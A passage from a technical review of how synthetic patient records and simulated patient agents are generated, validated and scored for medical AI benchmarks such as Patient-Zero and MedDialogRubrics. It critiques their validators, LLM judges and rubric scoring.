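Their own system offers a partial check on whether staging helps, because it also uses no text from real records, though it does use totals from a hospital collection, such as how often each symptom occurs. An LLM writes a complete draft, then revises it in three rounds. The first adjusts the whole set towards realistic frequencies, the second fills gaps in single sections, and the third removes contradictions between sections. In each round, a critic looks for faults, an adviser proposes a correction and a reviser makes it. Completeness rose from 77.1 to 91.2 and consistency from 87.9 to 93.8.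 Another method, which gave the LLM all the requirements for sections and documents at once and asked it to revise its own draft, raised consistency only to 88.5, so breaking the work into parts seems to matter more than revision alone.

Ning and colleagues scored records against the criteria they had used to revise them, so their result is also biased in the method's favor. But their system came first under all three judges, and four clinicians who read 200 records largely agreed with the main judge (a kappa of 0.833, where 1 is perfect agreement). Because of the extra work, generating 38,000 records on one graphics card took 36 hours, compared with 13 hours for direct generation.

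In the first version of Patient-Zero, staging mainly made the records more varied. With GPT-4o, BLEU, a measure of how much wording the records share, fell from 0.33 to 0.06, while the share of records judged medically accurate rose only from 95.79% to 97.00%. Most of the fall in BLEU came from the stages themselves, since it was already down to 0.07 when the LLM worked in stages without an outline. Variety matters for a test set because five hundred appendicitis charts with almost the same wording test a model little better than one chart does.

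### When invented records beat real ones

GPT-4.1 also scored real hospital records from MIMIC-IV. They received 92.73 for consistency, well below Patient-Zero's 99.12, and 45.44 for completeness.

The definition of completeness suggests that the score rewards a record for having every expected section. It can't be measuring realism, since nothing can resemble real records more than real records do. Real charts often lack sections because a clinician was in a hurry or because the information is stored elsewhere. MIMIC's free-text notes, for instance, come as a separate dataset, and a record without its notes could hardly score well on a checklist that includes a history and a physical examination.

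Gaps on this scale are normal. Ning and colleagues started with 1.82 million de-identified hospital records and removed those without an age, a sex, a main diagnosis or any of four basic text sections, which left 905,000. One of the generation methods they compared shows the LLM a real record as an example. Its accounts of the hospital stay scored lower for completeness than those of an LLM that had seen no example, and they suggest that the LLM copied the real record's omissions.

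Patient-Zero's published records tend instead to include too many test results. One describes a 21-year-old man with mild pneumonia who is stable or improving with medicines from the pharmacy. He has a chest X-ray, a full blood count, two tests for inflammation, a blood gas test that requires a needle in his wrist artery, and a sputum culture tested against ten antibiotics. Few doctors would order all this for him. The prompts ask for precise numbers, and a validator checks that all the important examinations have results, so the LLM fills in everything. A model that reads such a chart never has to decide what to do without a test result, which is a large part of a doctor's work.

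In the first version of the paper, Lai and colleagues show the same preference when they compare a one-pass record with a staged record of the same patient, a 42-year-old man with sciatica. The staged record is clearly better in that it says where the pain starts, how far down the leg it travels and that sitting makes it worse. But they also prefer it for saying that his father had back trouble and his uncle had slipped discs, and they count the one-pass record's family history of "None" as an error, although many real people with sciatica have no notable family history.

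Making records messier doesn't automatically make them realistic either. *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints* (Bazgir, Nasir and colleagues at Oracle Health, 2026) compares Synthea patients that staff had put through a demonstration record system with summary figures for a real group of patients. Race was unknown for 64.73% of the real patients and language for 63.53%, while the synthetic records had these fields mostly filled in. The synthetic records had less information than the real ones on preventive care, such as whether a patient with diabetes has had the yearly blood test.

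The team then revised the records to make them more realistic by its own measures. The share of patients without a usable result on any preventive measure fell from 38.94% to 3.11%, far below the real group's 30.45%, and the average distance from the real figures rose from 9.70 to 30.69. Bazgir and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's internal quality and its likeness to a real population are separate goals. They recommend checking frequencies within groups of patients as well as overall, which Patient-Zero's nine single-attribute comparisons do not do.

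### What the physicians thought

Lai and colleagues also asked senior hospital physicians whether a person or an AI had written each record. Across 112 judgments, the physicians judged that a person had written 60.7% of the Patient-Zero records and 75.0% of the real ones.

The physicians could not reliably tell real records from synthetic ones, since they attributed a quarter of the real ones to an AI. If half of the judgments were of Patient-Zero records and half were of real ones, the physicians were right about 57% of the time, slightly better than guessing. With that split, the 14-point difference could easily be due to chance. The test is also too small to rule out a real difference of that size or larger.

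The paper's account of the experiment mentions four physicians, but its ethics statement mentions two. A reported test comparing the raters' score levels fits two, because its result gives the published p-value of 0.8167 for two raters and would give about 0.997 for four. Perhaps four physicians sorted the records and two rated them. Lai and colleagues read the high p-value as strong agreement between raters, but it shows only that the raters were about equally generous on average, which is possible even if they disagreed about every record.

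The ratings ran from 1 to 5, and the paper prints two sets of averages that do not match:

| Quality rated | Patient-Zero, set A | Real, set A | Patient-Zero, set B | Real, set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 2.40 | 1.80 | 3.50 | 2.95 |
| Richness of detail | 3.40 | 1.90 | 3.85 | 3.45 |
| Consistency | 3.30 | 3.30 | 3.90 | 3.70 |
| Completeness | 3.00 | 2.20 | 4.00 | 3.15 |

Both sets put Patient-Zero well ahead on completeness and equal or nearly equal on consistency. The physicians thus saw little of the advantage in consistency over real charts that GPT-4.1 had found. They called the invented cases "overall complete and accurate" and complained mostly of small omissions, such as a meningitis patient whose fever appeared in the list of symptoms but not in the story of the illness. One physician wrote that the treatment plan in a real record was chaotic, because the patient had stopped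 a drug for three days and the note didn't say which drug. Lai and colleagues describe their own records as the most idealised of those compared, and treat the chaos in real records as a reason not to train models on them. That chaos is useful for testing, though, because a model that will work in a hospital has to notice when the name of a drug is missing.

A physician's judgment that a person wrote a record doesn't show that the medicine in it is sound either. The record of the woman with neurofibromatosis passed as human work. It includes an X-ray examination of her spinal arteries, an invasive procedure that seems excessive for occasional back pain relieved by stretching. According to the report, the injected dye stayed in the fluid around the spinal cord. That description fits a different procedure, because doctors inject the dye for this examination into the arteries.

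## Patient-Zero's validators: what they reject and what they miss

Patient-Zero output the neurofibromatosis record as finished, so its validators must have missed the misplaced dye. At each of the four stages, the software checks the new section before the next stage builds on it, and the LLM rewrites any section that fails. Lai and colleagues call this "verify-and-regenerate". Ordinary code checks whatever they could write as a rule, such as the order of dates. An LLM verifier looks for conflicts between sections, because these conflicts are too varied to list in advance.

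Validators can also edit notes. In *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026), an LLM compares each note with the patient's details and history up to that visit, then corrects the note. The LLM allows clinical detail that the history doesn't mention, as long as the two are consistent. The developers can run it repeatedly, with each pass checking the output of the last. This kind of editor discards no cases, but it could add a mistake on the final pass, which no later pass would check.

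### Eight groups of rules

Patient-Zero's code keeps a draft only if it satisfies every rule that applies. The rules fall into eight groups:

| Group | Example of a check | If the draft fails |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The length of the illness is positive and suits an acute or chronic disease | Draw the length again |
| Demographic | The patient's age is within the range for the disease | Draw the profile again |
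| Anatomical | A patient with a disease of the ovaries has ovaries | Reject the profile |
| Disease-specific | The record contains the findings that the disease requires | No specific action given |
| Comorbidity | The patient does not have two diagnoses that exclude each other | No specific action given |
| Temporal | Symptoms come before diagnosis, diagnosis before treatment, and treatment before response | Rewrite the course of the illness |
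| Physiological | A laboratory value fits the disease and its severity | Draw the value again |
| Cross-variable | The body mass index agrees with height and weight | Recalculate or regenerate |

Some failures take much more work to fix than others. A wrong body mass index only has to be recalculated, but a missing organ means starting again with a different patient.

Patient-Zero's physiological rules require a value to lie in an interval set for the disease and its severity, because a rule that accepted only healthy values would reject most patients who are ill. Mei Tan, the invented appendicitis patient, has a white cell count of 14.2 × 10⁹ per litre, which passes although it is above the normal range of 4 to 10. A count of 60 would fail, since it would point to another disease, such as leukaemia.

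Some people with appendicitis have a normal white cell count, which is unusual but valid. Suppose the interval for moderate appendicitis runs from 11 to 18 and the LLM gives a patient a count of 8.2. The code redraws the value until it is high enough. The patient stays in the set but is now a typical case, and a developer who looked only at the number of rejected patients would not see the change.

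Patient-Zero's rules allow a better solution because they accept a value within the "intended normal or pathological interval". A developer could decide in advance what share of appendicitis patients should have a normal white cell count and draw those patients' counts from the healthy range. The paper doesn't give its intervals, so it's unclear whether Patient-Zero does this.

An earlier appendectomy is a harder case. A draft that gives Mei an appendectomy at nine and appendicitis at 24 should normally fail, because the LLM most likely failed to keep her history consistent. However, surgeons leave a short stump when they remove an appendix, and in rare cases the stump becomes inflamed years later. Doctors can easily miss stump appendicitis because the appendix is recorded as removed, which makes it an excellent test case. A rule that appendicitis requires an appendix would reject every such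 patient. The developer can add an exception for drafts that explicitly describe an inflamed stump, but someone has to think of each exception first, and there are many across 98 diseases.

In *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues distinguish two kinds of synthetic record that match nobody in the real population, though they studied tables generated from real data. Some records are impossible, like a woman with prostate cancer. Others are possible but absent, like a man with breast cancer in a population with no such patients. Pilgram and colleagues counted both kinds together, and in the median dataset 99.1% of synthetic records matched nobody. This had almost no effect on the performance of predictive models trained on the data. A validator that accepted only combinations already seen in real patients would therefore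 reject nearly everything, for very little benefit.

### How the LLM verifier decides

The verifier, GPT-4.1, has no extra training for the task. It receives the patient's structured data, the output of the earlier stages and the relevant medical guidelines, and labels the new section consistent, neutral or contradictory. It uses "contradictory" only when the section conflicts with a stated fact about the patient, text from an earlier stage, or a constraint based on guidelines. If the evidence is insufficient, the label is "neutral" and the section passes. The LLM rewrites a contradictory section up to three times, leaving the rest of the record unchanged. The paper doesn't explain what happens if the section is still contradictory after the third attempt.

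This conservative rule should protect unusual patients from rejection, but it lets omissions through, because a missing statement contradicts nothing. The meningitis patient's story, for example, left out the fever. After the physicians noticed that error, Lai and colleagues added a check that the main symptoms on the list also appear in the story.

Lai and colleagues print two drafts that the verifier rejected, and both rejections are debatable. One draft describes a 76-year-old man with localised colorectal cancer, whose severity the code had set to "mild". The LLM gave him fatigue, poor appetite, 3 kg of weight loss and iron-deficiency anaemia, and the verifier rejected these symptoms as too serious for a mild case. But a tumour can bleed enough to cause anaemia while it is still confined to the bowel, so a real patient could have these symptoms. They conflict only with the label "mild",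 which doctors don't use to grade cancer.

The other draft describes a 44-year-old woman with compensated cirrhosis, in which the liver is scarred but still works. She has had mild abdominal fullness and swelling for six months, but the draft states that she has no ascites, the fluid that collects in the abdomen when cirrhosis is advanced. The verifier rejected this as a contradiction because ascites is the main cause of swelling in cirrhosis. According to the published explanation, gas or obesity could also cause the swelling, but the draft mentions neither. By the verifier's own definitions, a symptom without a stated cause is neutral. Lai and colleagues nevertheless present the draft as an example of a physiologically impossible record.

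The wording of the prompts may be responsible. The definitions of the three labels are cautious, but the published prompts for reviewing a draft tell the model to "evaluate strict compliance" with a list of criteria, including that the number and intensity of symptoms match the stated severity. A model that follows this instruction closely will reject records of patients who have a mild disease but feel worse than expected, even though such patients are common in clinics.

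Lai and colleagues acknowledge a different false rejection from the system's other use, in which the same verifier checks what a patient agent says in conversation. The patient mentioned having had aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, and denied having heart failure. The record listed no heart failure and no known congenital valve disease. Aortic stenosis often develops with age, so the answer was compatible with the record. The verifier marked it as contradictory, apparently because it treated all aortic stenosis as congenital. Lai and colleagues add that the verifier can also fail on subtle questions of timing and on numerical trends, and they do not treat its approval as proof that a patient is physiologically sound.

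Some faults get past both kinds of validator. Besides the misplaced dye, the neurofibromatosis record includes a thoracic spine MRI that reports a bulging disc between the fourth and fifth lumbar vertebrae. That disc is in the lower back, well below the area a thoracic scan normally covers. A short table of the vertebrae each scan covers would have caught this, but people usually write such rules only after seeing the error.

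### What each part contributes

Lai and colleagues measured what each part of the system adds by removing the parts in turn, generating 200 records in each setting and having GPT-4.1 score them. In the "controlled sampling" step, code draws the patient's attributes before the LLM writes anything.

| Setting | Consistency | Loss of consistency | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.86 | | 99.55 |
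| Checking only the finished record | 92.26 | 3.60 | 97.75 |
| No deterministic rules | 88.60 | 7.26 | 95.87 |
| No controlled sampling | 86.26 | 9.60 | 90.49 |
| No LLM verifier | 84.92 | 10.94 | 96.36 |
| Staging alone | 80.46 | 15.40 | 97.72 |

Checking at every stage scores only 3.60 points higher than checking once at the end, a gap in the direction one would expect if early mistakes spread. Having all the checks seems to matter more than when they run, since a system that runs them all at the end still outscores one that checks at every stage but lacks either the rules or the verifier.

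Removing the rules, the sampling and the verifier one at a time lowers the score by a combined 27.80 points, but removing all three together, which leaves only staging, lowers it by only 15.40. This may be because a record's first contradiction takes away most of the points it is going to lose, so a second makes little difference. The completeness scores are odder still, since staging alone scores 97.72, more than seven points above the system that lacks only controlled sampling. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

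As in the comparison with one-pass records, GPT-4.1 was both verifier and judge, but this time it also wrote the records. Suppose a batch of drafts contains 100 contradictions and GPT-4.1 can detect 70 of them. It sends those 70 back for correction as the verifier, then misses the other 30 as the judge and gives the batch a perfect score. Using the same model as the writer makes this worse, because a model that treats all aortic stenosis as congenital will write records on that assumption, approve them and score them highly.

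This experiment probably understates what the deterministic rules contribute relative to the verifier. Code recalculates a body mass index exactly, but GPT-4.1, which scores the records, may miss that a stated 24 should be 27. If the rules correct an error that GPT-4.1 would have missed, the score doesn't rise. The ranking of the verifier above the rules (10.94 points against 7.26) is therefore unreliable. The scores do support a weaker conclusion, that GPT-4.1 finds fewer contradictions in the full system's records. Measuring how many contradictions there really are would require a different judge, or physicians reading the records from each setting.

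### How well language models detect contradictions

Several recent studies have tested this kind of checking on texts with known errors. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-4o caught about 79% of general documents with one planted self-contradiction and wrongly flagged about 30% of documents without one.

A developer who adds written notes to Synthea's coded records has to check that the two agree. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Error-Free EHRs*, studied this task on 105 real notes from MIMIC-III, an older MIMIC dataset. Annotators compared 8,042 items in the notes with the hospital's tables. The best automated system, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, found and correctly labelled 73% to 80% of the items, depending on the type of note, and about 72% of the labels it gave were right. These figures come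 from the more lenient of two scoring methods. They also include items on which the note and the tables agreed, so they don't measure the share of contradictions caught. Every model's most common error was reaching a conclusion before looking at enough of the tables.

Annotators found that the tables did not support 27% of the items in these real notes, and 42% of those in discharge summaries. A validator that removes every disagreement between note and table therefore produces a chart that is much more consistent than real hospital charts.

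Other studies test whether models can detect medical errors, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug, which a verifier also has to recognise. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) used MEDEC, a public collection of notes that are either correct or contain exactly one error. GPT-5 judged 66.9% of 925 test notes correctly, while two doctors had previously scored 79.6% and 71.6%. GPT-5 scored 57.6% on the 328 real hospital notes with planted errors and 72.0% on the rest, which came from exam questions.

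Much of the shortfall came from the instructions. With the standard prompt, the open model Qwen3-32B wrongly flagged 76.2% of the sound notes derived from exam questions. Myles and colleagues then used software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that work best. GPT-5's accuracy rose to 78.5%, close to the better doctor's. The best prompt included instructions to be conservative and not to count acceptable variations in practice as errors. Lai and colleagues built the same advice into their labels, but their request for "strict compliance" may undo it.

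Detecting an error and locating it are different skills. In the English part of *MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o correctly judged whether a case contained an error 59.6% of the time, but identified the faulty sentence only 34.6% of the time. The best model, Doubao-1.5, scored 77.9% and 77.4%. Patient-Zero rewrites only the section that the verifier flags, so if the verifier flags the wrong one, the LLM will rewrite a sound section to fit the mistake.

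Specialised checkers can do far better. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes a model trained only to compare statements in an X-ray report with evidence from the image. It flagged 97.7% of 262 inconsistent items and 0.6% of 262 consistent ones. Performance also depends on how much information the checker is given. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120b checked medical physics calculations for planted errors. When it checked results, it caught 97% of the errors but also flagged 25% of the correct calculations. When it checked worksheets, it caught 83% of the errors and flagged 5% of the correct calculations.

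Two studies measured what checkers let through in text written by language models. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), a checker for clinical summaries accepted 2,628 statements as supported, but 288 of them (11%) were not. For *MeditronFO* (2026), a clinician audited 60 synthetic medical items and found factual errors in six and hallucinations in four. Two LLM judges each caught three of the six and one of the four. These numbers are small, but the same judges also disagreed on a larger sample of 200 synthetic vignettes, where one flagged 26% for one type of fault and the other flagged 8%.

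Most of these studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may well do better. But GPT-4.1 is from the same period, so the results are a reasonable guide to what it might have missed in Patient-Zero's records.

### Missed defects and lost atypical cases

Lai and colleagues do not report how often their validators are wrong, so this example uses made-up numbers. Suppose the LLM writes 1,000 drafts, of which 200 are defective and 800 are sound. Of the sound drafts, 80 (10%) describe atypical patients, such as the one with appendicitis and a normal white cell count. The validators catch 85% of the defective drafts and wrongly reject 40 of the sound ones, 24 of them atypical.

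| Drafts | Written | Rejected | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 200 | 170 | 30 |
| Sound, typical | 720 | 16 | 704 |
| Sound, atypical | 80 | 24 | 56 |
| Total | 1,000 | 210 | 790 |

The defective share falls from 20% to 3.8% (30 of 790). If each of the remaining 30 defects makes the answer key wrong, a system that answers every case correctly will score about 96%, and testers cannot use the set to distinguish between two systems near that level.

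The validator rejected 30% of the sound atypical drafts but only 2% of the sound typical ones, so the atypical share of the sound cases fell from 10% to 7.4% (56 of 760). A system that gets 90% of typical cases right and 50% of atypical ones would score 86.0% on all 800 sound drafts and 87.1% on the 760 the validator accepted. That difference is too small to give a tester reason to suspect the validator.

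Rewriting the rejected drafts instead of discarding them doesn't solve this. If the new drafts are no better than the first ones, 3.8% of those that pass will still be defective, so a finished set of 1,000 would contain about 38 defective records. Rewriting may also hide the loss of atypical patients. If the LLM removed the abdominal swelling from the record of the woman with cirrhosis, the record would pass, but the set would have one more ordinary case of cirrhosis.

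Tests of diagnosis give some support to the assumption that validators reject atypical patients more often. *SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 language models could tell if a particular diagnosis applied, using data from the first day of real intensive care stays. When the patients had the disease but their results differed widely from each other, the best model recognised it only 53% of the time. The models were much better at ruling out a disease than at confirming one. GPT-4o was right for 85% of patients without the disease and 50% of those with it.

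This evidence is indirect because Patient-Zero's verifier is given the diagnosis and only has to decide whether the record fits it. The verifier also receives the patient's history and symptoms, which Yu and colleagues left out. Some of their numbers look wrong too. For one model, the share of pairs in which it recognised the disease in both patients is higher than the share of individual patients in whom it did so, which is impossible if both figures cover the same pairs.

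Patient-Zero's own variety scores show that the LLM verifier did not make the text more uniform. Without the verifier, the records shared more of their wording (21.40, compared with 15.27 for the full system, where lower is more varied) and mentioned fewer different medical terms. But these scores only measure variety in words and terms, so a set of records could score well even if they all described textbook appendicitis.

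The next table applies the published error rates to the same 1,000 drafts to give some idea of how much the example's results could change. None of these rates comes from checking whole patient records, so the rows are only a rough guide.

| Checker | Defects caught | False alarms | Defects kept | Sound drafts lost | Defective share of kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up example | 85% | 5% | 30 | 40 | 3.8% |
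| GPT-4o, general documents | 79% | 30% | 43 | 238 | 7.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, results | 97% | 25% | 6 | 200 | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, worksheets | 83% | 5% | 34 | 40 | 4.3% |
| Trained X-ray checker | 97.7% | 0.6% | 5 | 5 | 0.6% |

gpt-oss-120b leaves far fewer defects when it checks results than when it checks worksheets (last column), but it also rejects 200 sound drafts instead of 40. Drafts are easy to generate, so this hardly matters if the rejected sound drafts are a random sample. If they mostly describe unusual patients, new drafts from the same system won't restore those cases.

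Developers can tell which it is by having a physician read samples of both the accepted records and the rejected drafts. In the made-up example, 50 accepted records would contain about two defects, and 50 rejected drafts would contain about ten sound ones, about six of them atypical.

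## MedDialogRubrics and PatientAgentBench: simulated patients who answer questions

A model that reads the finished chart of Mei Tan, the invented appendicitis patient, gets her symptoms, history and ultrasound result all at once, but a doctor who meets her hears that her stomach hurts and has to ask for the rest. To test how well a system asks, developers give the record to a patient agent and have the system interview it. Mistakes can come from the record or from the patient agent, which may omit a symptom, invent one, or wrongly confirm one that the system suggests.

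Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay, published the benchmark *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) in January 2026. It adapts Patient-Zero's staged generation to produce simulated patients for interviews. The paper gives the number of cases as 5,200 in its abstract and conclusion but as "more than 4,700" in its description of the experiments, and doesn't explain the difference.

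### From disease profile to opening complaint

Each disease has a profile that follows a fixed template. The profile lists core symptoms (required for the diagnosis), auxiliary symptoms (common but optional) and red-flag symptoms (which point to a severe or urgent case). It also covers risk factors, the usual course of the disease, and other illnesses with overlapping symptoms. For appendicitis, abdominal pain would be a core symptom, nausea an auxiliary one and a rigid abdomen a red flag. The overlapping illnesses would include kidney stones and ectopic pregnancy. The content comes from clinical guidelines, textbooks, the medical reference service UpToDate and two Chinese online health encyclopedias.

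The software then draws the patient's demographics, severity, time of onset, other illnesses and habits. LLMs write the record in stages, as in Patient-Zero. The clinical details include relevant symptoms the patient does not have, because a doctor will ask about them and the patient agent needs an answer. Finally, another LLM reads the whole record and writes the chief complaint, which is what the patient says first.

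Automated validators check the case for four faults. Gong and colleagues name the faults without giving cases, so the examples here are only illustrations:

| Fault | A case that would fail |
|---|---|
| A required symptom is missing | Appendicitis without abdominal pain |
| The time course contradicts itself | Pain that began yesterday and has lasted a week |
| Demographics and risk factors do not fit | Alcoholic liver disease in a seven-year-old |
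| The case overlaps with a distractor illness | Appendicitis that could equally be a kidney stone |

The software revises or discards a case that fails. Like Patient-Zero's rules, the first check catches careless drafts but probably removes some atypical patients too. A strict version of the last check would remove the cases that need the most skill, because doctors interview patients largely to tell apart illnesses with overlapping symptoms. It would also bring little benefit here, because the benchmark scores the doctor's questions and not the final diagnosis, so a patient with two possible diagnoses doesn't harm the scoring.

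The paper doesn't report how many cases failed, or whether the validators were rules in code or LLM verifiers. It also doesn't say that physicians reviewed the cases, since the clinical experts reviewed only the scoring criteria. An expert who decides whether a question suits a case presumably reads the case first and may notice an impossible history, but Gong and colleagues don't describe a way to send such a case back.

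### Holding the patient to the record

Gong and colleagues split each record into atomic facts, the smallest statements it contains, such as that the patient has headaches, that they have lasted two weeks, or that bright light brings them on. DeepSeek-V3, the LLM that plays the patient, has to answer from this list, and the software checks each reply against it before the doctor sees the reply. If the patient claims to smoke but the record describes a non-smoker, the software suppresses the reply, adds a warning to the prompt and has the LLM answer again. The warning stays in the prompt for the rest of the conversation so that the patient doesn't repeat the mistake.

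The researchers tested the patient agent with a plain prompt, then with the atomic facts, and then with the correction loop as well. A hallucination is a statement the LLM made up.

| Version | Hallucination rate | Relevance of answers | Human-like behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.129 | 0.920 | 0.689 |
| With atomic facts | 0.076 | 0.951 | 1.000 |
| With atomic facts and correction loop | 0.049 | 0.992 | 1.000 |

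The atomic facts brought the larger improvement. The paper lists "hallucination-free" simulation among its contributions, but the last row contradicts this. The loop may be unable to lower the rate much further, because it checks for replies that conflict with the record, and an invented symptom that the record never mentions does not conflict with it.

Gong and colleagues don't define the rate. If it is the share of replies that contain an invention, and inventions occur independently, at least one would appear in about 45% of twelve-turn conversations with the full version and 81% of those with the plain prompt.

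Patient-Zero also has a patient agent, and Lai and colleagues gave it a memory with two parts, the fixed facts of the record and a growing log of the conversation. The LLM verifier that checks Patient-Zero's drafts also compares each reply with this memory, and the patient agent rewrites any contradiction before the doctor sees it. If a reply contains a new fact that conflicts with nothing in the memory, the doctor sees the reply unchanged and the software adds the fact to the log. So if Mei mentions that she ate at a restaurant the evening before, she will say the same when the doctor returns to the subject.

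Lai and colleagues tested this with an LLM doctor that they had instructed to try to trip the patient up, and compared it with a version that accepted every reply unchecked:

| Measure | Without the verifier | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that do not contradict the record | 81.36% | 100% |
| Hallucination rate | 10.45% | 1.82% |
| Leading questions resisted | 69.17% | 97.22% |
| Factual recall | 7.88 | 33.27 |

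The resistance to leading questions matters most for a test, because LLMs tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. If a doctor model wrongly suspects a heart attack and asks Mei whether the pain spreads to her left arm, an agreeable patient will say yes even if it doesn't, and that answer will seem to support the wrong diagnosis.

The 100% score is less informative because the system had already filtered the replies with the same kind of check that produced it. The hallucination rates are consistent with a sample of 220 replies, in which case 1.82% would be only four replies.

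The version without the verifier also hallucinated more than a much simpler one, which gave the patient agent the record as ordinary text and had a hallucination rate of 4.55%. This is probably because an unchecked error enters the log and the patient agent then treats it as fact.

Factual recall compares the key facts that came up in the conversation with those in the record, and it falls if facts are missing or wrong. It depends on what the doctor asked, so a score of 33.27 out of 100 doesn't necessarily mean the patient answered poorly. A patient who volunteered the whole record would score far higher but be much less realistic. The score doesn't separate missing facts the doctor never asked about from those the patient failed to give.

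Human raters have checked other patient agents. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians read 32 conversations and judged 96.9% of the patient's turns consistent with the source record. In *VeriSim* (2026), human raters found no invented symptoms or contradictions of the record in 93.3% of conversations. VeriSim's lower figure may be the better result because it counts whole conversations, each of which has many turns. At an error rate of 3.1% per turn, about 31% of twelve-turn conversations would contain an error.

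An LLM judge can check many more statements. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) reports that a judge checked 8,210 medical concepts expressed by simulated patients and labelled 96.6% accurate, 1.1% inaccurate and 2.3% unsupported. The judge agreed well with human annotators overall (kappa 0.78). On 292 concepts that the researchers had altered, the kappa was only 0.24, although the judge and the annotators still mostly agreed on which were inaccurate.

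Without a comparison of this kind, a judge's score is weak evidence. *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test of simulated patients with depression, cites earlier work in which LLM judges' fidelity scores and experts' ratings showed opposite trends. *OpenHospital* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated hospital with 12,000 synthetic patients. Its quality scores call for caution because GPT-5.2, not physicians, assigned them. The patients' records scored 4.41 out of 5 for medical consistency, and their answers scored 4.36 for accuracy. One useful safeguard is that the patient agents are given their symptoms and history but not their diagnosis or test results, so they can't reveal the diagnosis.

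### Questions the record does not answer

No record covers everything a doctor might ask. Suppose the doctor asks Mei whether it hurts to urinate, and her record doesn't mention it. Either answer could affect the diagnosis, because a "yes" would suggest a urinary infection and a "no" would make one less likely.

Gong and colleagues have the patient improvise a plausible answer that doesn't contradict the record. This keeps the conversation natural, but it conflicts with their aim of a patient who behaves the same way for every model. Mei may tell one doctor model that she has no pain when she urinates and another that she has a little, so the two models are no longer tested on the same case. Patient-Zero's log keeps answers consistent within a conversation but not between conversations. A tester could solve this by saving each improvised answer and reusing it for every later model.

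*DIPSY* (2026), a test of psychiatric interviews, instead instructs the patient agent to express uncertainty or say that it has not noticed such a symptom. Three experts who rated how faithfully the agent kept to its profile still disagreed. One counted any denial of a symptom that the profile didn't mention as a violation, while the other two accepted such denials. Fidelity scores may therefore differ between studies because the raters applied different rules to symptoms missing from the record.

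### Scoring the interview

For each MedDialogRubrics case, the scorer has a list of things a competent doctor would ask. An LLM proposes several candidate lists, using a database of guideline knowledge. A second LLM scores each list for qualities such as relevance and coverage, and a verifier checks fixed requirements, for example whether the list includes the red flags in the guidelines. Another LLM revises any list that falls short.

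Three clinical experts then vote separately to keep or delete each criterion, and they can suggest changes to the wording. A criterion needs at least two votes to be kept, after which the software merges duplicates and applies the experts' suggestions. The final set has more than 60,000 criteria, so the experts must have cast at least 180,000 votes, which would take 1,000 hours at twenty seconds a vote. The paper doesn't report how many criteria the experts deleted or how often they disagreed.

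Each criterion has a weight for its importance, and the score for a case is

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

With made-up criteria and weights, an interview with Mei might come out like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Did the doctor ask? |
|---|---|---|
| Where the pain began and whether it has moved | 5 | Yes |
| Whether she could be pregnant | 5 | No |
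| Fever or vomiting | 4 | Yes |
| Earlier operations on the abdomen | 3 | No |
| Drug allergies | 2 | Yes |
| Effect on work and sleep | 1 | Yes |

The doctor meets four of the six criteria, worth 12 of the 20 points, and scores 60%. Without weights, the score would be 67%. The weighted score is lower because the doctor forgot to ask a 24-year-old woman with abdominal pain about pregnancy, a dangerous omission. The doctor may still have diagnosed appendicitis correctly, but the score wouldn't show it.

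The text and the printed formula differ on negative weights, which would presumably apply to things a doctor should not do. According to the text, the software divides by the sum of the positive weights only, but the formula divides by the sum of all the weights. Suppose Mei's list also had a criterion with a weight of −5 for recommending a laxative, and the doctor didn't recommend one. The score would stay at 60% by the text's method but rise to 80% (12 of 15) by the formula.

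Three LLM judges (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) decide by majority vote whether the doctor met each criterion. In another passage Gong and colleagues name only DeepSeek-V3 as the evaluator, so it's unclear which arrangement produced the main results. They compared the majority vote with experts' judgments on 300 cases and got F1 scores of 75% to 79%. F1 combines the share of the experts' labels that the judges found with the share of the judges' labels that were right. The paper doesn't report how well the experts agreed with each other, so readers can't compare these scores with agreement between humans.

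Errors at this rate can distort the results considerably. Suppose the judges are wrong about 23% of the criteria a doctor met and 23% of those the doctor missed, and all criteria have equal weight. A doctor who met every criterion would score 77%, and one who met none would score 23%. A measured score of 52% would correspond to a true score of about 54%, but a measured 33% would correspond to only about 19%. The true gap between a strong and a weak model with these scores would be almost twice the measured gap.

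Gong and colleagues tested four models from 2025 in the role of doctor. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, levelling off at about 52% after nine or ten turns. DeepSeek-R1 stopped near 40%, and Qwen3-235B never got much above 30% to 35%. GPT-5 started slowly but was still improving at the end. These models are no longer current, and newer ones may score higher than 52%.

Even for the models of 2025, 52% may understate their skill. Cases average about twelve criteria, and the researchers capped the interview at twelve turns, so a doctor who asked one question per turn could get full marks only if every question met a new criterion. (The paper nevertheless reports GPT-5's best result at 13 or more turns.) It's also unclear what the percentage measures. Gong and colleagues conclude that the best model misses nearly half of the experts' criteria, but their graph's caption describes the share of the model's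 questions that matched a criterion. By the second definition, a model that missed nothing important could still score 52% if it asked many extra questions.

### A record that the assistant can change

MedDialogRubrics tests only the interview, while *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) also tests what an AI system does with the answers. Amazon released it in July 2026 for assistants that patients talk to directly, for instance to book an appointment, renew a prescription or ask about a symptom.

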